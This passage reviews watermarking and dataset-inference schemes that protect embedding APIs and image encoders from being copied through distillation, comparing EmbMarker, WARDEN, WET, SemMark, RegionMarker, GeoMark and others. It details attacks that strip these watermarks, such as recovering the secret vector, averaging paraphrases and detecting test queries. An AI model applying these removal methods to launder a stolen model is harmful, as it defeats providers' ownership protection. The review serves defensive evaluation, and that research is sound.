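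The EmbMarker paper tested the watermark with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 as the target and BERT-based copies, on film reviews, two news collections and spam emails. On all four datasets, the copies placed trigger texts closer to the secret vector than other texts, with a p-value below 10⁻⁵. The difference in cosine similarity was 0.04 for the film reviews and 0.13 for one of the news collections. The watermark changed downstream accuracy by at most 0.21 points. Few or none of the attacker's texts contained four trigger words, so the copies must have combined what they learned from texts with fewer.

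The loss of accuracy is small only if the texts are short. If each trigger word appears in 0.75% of short passages, and words occur independently, a document 100 passages long would contain about ten of the 20 trigger words. The API would then return only the secret vector, which contains no information about the document. A provider that accepts long documents would have to change the weighting.

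An attacker could also rotate the copy's vectors or reorder their coordinates, which would make a comparison with t meaningless. Peng and colleagues therefore modified the scheme so that t is the embedding of a secret text. The provider asks the suspect to embed that text, then compares the suspect's other embeddings with the result. They proved that transformations that preserve similarities do not affect this test.

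### What WARDEN and WET repair

EmbMarker assumes that the attacker can't find the secret vector. But all the marked embeddings are shifted towards that vector, and *WARDEN* (Shetty, Teng and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can use this to recover the vector and remove its direction from the embeddings. After removal, the p-value wasn't below Peng and colleagues' threshold on any of the four datasets. The attack lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on film reviews and by less than two points on the news collections.

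Their replacement, WARDEN, uses several secret vectors, each with its own trigger words. An attacker may miss some of them, and the provider needs to detect only one. But taking the best of several tests makes false accusations more likely. With ten independent tests at a threshold of 0.05, an encoder that was not copied has a 40% chance of being flagged by at least one. Shetty, Teng and colleagues saw false positives when they used many vectors, and advise providers to look at the size of the difference as well as the p-value. Dividing the threshold by the number of vectors would also limit false positives.

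WARDEN still depends on the attacker's texts keeping their trigger words. In *WET*, Shetty, Xu and Lau (2024) got around this by paraphrasing each text several times and training the copy on the average embedding, which dilutes the watermark. On the spam dataset, WARDEN's test scored 97.4 at separating marked from unmarked texts, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. Paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 lowered the score to 68.9 and the copy's accuracy by only 1.7 points. *Your Semantic-Independent Watermark is Fragile* (2024) attacks the related assumption that a watermark can be independent of a text's meaning.

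WET, the scheme that Shetty, Xu and Lau proposed instead, has no trigger words. The provider multiplies every embedding by a secret matrix T and scales the result to length 1. To test a suspect, it applies the inverse transformation to the suspect's vectors and checks whether they match the provider's own clean embeddings. Averaging paraphrases doesn't remove T, because

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\alpha_i\,T e_i = T\left(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\alpha_i\,e_i\right)$$

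where P is the number of paraphrases and the α's are the scaling factors.

WET lacks the modified EmbMarker's protection against rotation, because its inverse transformation works only if the suspect's coordinates are in their original order. The provider could try to restore the order by fitting a linear map from the suspect's vectors to its own, but because the secret is itself a linear map, the fit might make an independent encoder appear to carry the watermark too. Customers would also have to re-embed their existing indexes when the provider introduced WET.

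Shetty's master's thesis, *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025), gives a longer account of the paraphrasing attack and WET. It is dated December 2025, but Shetty signed its declaration in October 2024, and much of its two main chapters also appears in the WET paper. The thesis describes an abandoned design that hid extra coordinates among the real ones. The WET paper explains that the extra coordinates were easy to identify from their correlations and their importance to a classifier.

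### Watermarks tied to meaning

Another weakness of trigger words is that a test query made of four unrelated words looks odd, so a suspect can recognise it and return a random vector. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Essence to Defense*, trained a detector for such queries. It defeated EmbMarker, WARDEN and EspeW (a 2024 scheme that marks only some coordinates) on all four datasets.

SemMark marks regions of the embedding space instead of words. Secret planes divide the space into regions, and the API marks every embedding that falls in a randomly chosen half of them. A small neural network computes the mark from the embedding, so similar texts get similar marks and there is no single secret vector to recover. The provider can test a suspected copy with ordinary sentences from marked and unmarked regions.

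SemMark passed every test reported in Li and colleagues' main experiments, with p-values below 10⁻⁶. The attacks removed common directions, reduced the number of coordinates, or used the query detector. Downstream accuracy fell by at most 0.5 points. These experiments did not include paraphrasing, though a paraphrase should usually stay in the same region.

In *RegionMarker*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a similar division of the space but give each marked region one fixed secret vector. They did test paraphrasing, and on film reviews and spam the p-values stayed below 0.05 under all five attacks. That threshold is ten times the one Peng and colleagues proposed. Some results, such as the one for direction removal on film reviews, are given only as "below 0.05", so they don't show that the scheme would meet the stricter threshold.

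Giving each region a fixed vector can also lead to false accusations. Suppose a marked region contains texts about sport and its secret vector is the embedding of a text about cycling. Any good encoder places sport texts closer to the cycling text than it places recipes or tax forms, so the test would flag an encoder that wasn't copied. When Li and colleagues replaced SemMark's network with one fixed vector, the test wrongly flagged copies trained on clean vectors for all four datasets.

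Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*, found the same problem in their reimplementation of RegionMarker, which flagged clean copies on three of four datasets. They had no official code and were promoting a competing scheme, but the two experiments support the same explanation.

GeoMark uses one secret vector and five anchor points that lie far from it and from each other. The API marks the 4% of embeddings nearest to each anchor. Before marking, these texts tend to be no closer to the secret vector than other texts, and are often further away. On one news collection, their similarity to the secret vector was 0.027 lower than that of other texts in clean copies, and 0.092 higher in marked copies. The test detects only unusual closeness, so placing the anchors far from the secret vector makes a false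 accusation less likely.

The table shows how many of the four datasets gave a p-value below 0.05 in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The last column gives the cosine similarity between marked and clean embeddings.

| Scheme | No attack | Common directions removed | Paraphrased by GPT-4o-mini | Coordinates shifted | Cut to 1,024 numbers | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARDEN | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.98 |
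| EspeW | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.97 |
| WET | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Test not possible | About 0 |
| GeoMark | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.98 |

GeoMark would also have passed at the stricter threshold of 0.005, and it lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points. A rotation can reduce similarity to about 0 without changing any search results, so WET's similarity of about 0 does not by itself show that it damaged the embeddings. WET lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

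Results for the older schemes vary between papers. EspeW survived direction removal in tests by Chen and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, but failed on three of four datasets in tests by Li and colleagues. On film reviews, WARDEN survived paraphrasing by machine translation in Chen and colleagues' tests but not in Yang and colleagues'. All three groups used the same OpenAI model and the same four datasets, and built their copies from BERT, so the differences probably come from the details of the attacks and reimplementations.

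These three papers report average p-values from a few runs. A court would want to know how often a test detects real copies and how often it wrongly flags independent encoders, and measuring those rates would take many encoders of both kinds. The papers also test whether marked vectors remain useful for classification, but not for search. If a marked vector has a similarity of 0.98 to the clean one, its similarity to a search query could change by up to 0.2, which is enough to reorder many results.

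### Watermarks for image encoders

SSLGuard, which Cong, He and Zhang proposed in 2022, puts a watermark into the encoder itself. The provider continues training the encoder until images with a secret patch produce vectors that a private decoder turns into a secret key. During this training, the provider also trains a copy, as an attacker would, and adjusts the watermark so that the copy inherits it. To test a suspect encoder, the provider sends it patched images and runs the returned vectors through the decoder. Cong and colleagues reported that the watermark survived pruning, fine-tuning and copying through queries.

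A thief might sell a classifier built on the stolen encoder that returns only labels, so the provider can't check its embeddings for a watermark. SSL-WM, a watermark by Lv and colleagues, covers that case. The provider trains the encoder to give nearly the same vector to all images with a secret pattern. Any classifier built on the encoder should then give most of these images the same label, whatever its task, and the provider can check the labels. The reported robustness tests included fine-tuning and pruning, which start from the encoder's weights, so surviving them doesn't show that the watermark would survive copying through an API.

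For models that handle both images and text, *Your Semantic-Independent Watermark is Fragile* describes VLP-Marker (2023) as an extension of the trigger approach.

### Traces of the training data

In 2022, Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues proposed dataset inference for self-supervised encoders. It needs no watermark, so it doesn't affect customers. An encoder usually represents the images it trained on slightly differently from new ones, and a copy can inherit this difference even if the attacker never saw the training images.

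The provider splits its private training images into two parts and sends both to the suspect, along with unseen images from the same source. It fits a statistical model p to the vectors for the first part. It then compares how well this model predicts the vectors for the second part and for the unseen images:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\,\log p\big(\hat f(x_{\text{train}})\big)-\operatorname{mean}\,\log p\big(\hat f(x_{\text{unseen}})\big)$$

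Here f̂ is the suspect encoder. If Δ is significantly above zero, the suspect treats the provider's training images as more familiar, which is evidence of copying. Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues found this difference in stolen image encoders but not in independently trained ones.

The test assumes that the two sets of images differ only in whether the provider trained on them. If the training photographs came from one website and the unseen ones from another, an encoder that was not copied could also show a difference. The provider also has to send private training data to the party it suspects of copying, unless a trusted third party runs the test.

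### A copy distilled from two providers

An attacker can train one copy on joined vectors from two providers, as Tamber and colleagues did with Cohere and OpenAI. None of the watermark experiments described here covers this case. WARDEN's experiments assume that the copy learned only from one provider's watermarked vectors, and WARDEN leaves services with several owners to future work.

A calculation suggests that some watermarks would survive in a weaker form. Joining the vectors averages the two encoders' similarities. If the second provider's encoder shows no difference between trigger texts and other texts, EmbMarker's difference would halve, from 0.13 to about 0.06 on the news collection and from 0.04 to 0.02 on film reviews. The first provider could partly make up for this by sending more test texts. If both providers used watermarks, each might detect its own.

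The calculation applies to schemes that test the suspect's embedding of a secret text, such as the modified EmbMarker and GeoMark. A provider using WET would first have to find which coordinates came from its encoder, and a rotation of the joined vector would mix those coordinates with the others.

### A copy that keeps only the layer before the output

An attacker can also discard the final matrix W and sell the shorter vector h, which worked about as well for search in Tamber and colleagues' tests. In the closest watermark experiments, the attacker cuts vectors to 1,024 numbers or compresses them. Both methods start from the vectors the copy is trained to match, whereas h comes from inside the copy, and similarities between h vectors can differ from those between output vectors.

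The watermark probably remains in h, since the copy computes its marked output Wh from h alone. How strongly it shows in similarities between h vectors depends on W. Researchers could measure this with little extra work by removing the last layer from copies they have already trained and repeating the test.

The provider may also be able to reconstruct the missing layer by sending ordinary texts to the suspect encoder and fitting a matrix that maps its short vectors to the provider's embeddings. Li and colleagues fitted such a matrix when they tested SemMark on compressed vectors, but they fitted it to marked embeddings, which could add part of the watermark to the vectors of an encoder that was not copied. Their main results don't include a test of a clean copy with the same fitting step. Fitting the matrix to unmarked embeddings would reduce the risk.

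Dataset inference avoids this problem in principle, because it fits its statistical model to whatever vectors the suspect returns. It is unknown whether the training data leaves as strong a trace in h. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) aims for evidence that survives the three changes to the vectors named in its title, but dropping a layer is generally a different kind of change.

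### An independent model trained on the same public data

A false accusation is most likely when two companies have trained on the same public texts or images. This is a basic problem for dataset inference. If both companies trained on MS MARCO, both encoders may represent its passages differently from unseen text, and the test can't distinguish a copy from a rival encoder trained on the same data. The provider therefore has to test with examples that no one else could have trained on, which a company that trained only on public data doesn't have.

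Watermarks should produce fewer false positives, because a secret vector or matrix is not in the public data. But the evidence is indirect. The "innocent" encoders in the EmbMarker, WARDEN, SemMark and GeoMark papers are copies of the same OpenAI model, trained on its unwatermarked vectors. They show that the test doesn't flag copying without a watermark, but not how it treats an encoder that was trained independently. The false positives of the region schemes suggest that shared geometry could cause the test to flag independent encoders too, and testing a few dozen public encoders would show how often this happens.

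An innocent developer's encoder can also carry a genuine watermark. If published embeddings, such as Cohere's, were watermarked, any encoder trained on them would inherit the watermark, even if its developer never queried the provider. A positive test would show that the encoder learned from the provider's vectors, but the provider would still have to prove who collected them and under what terms.
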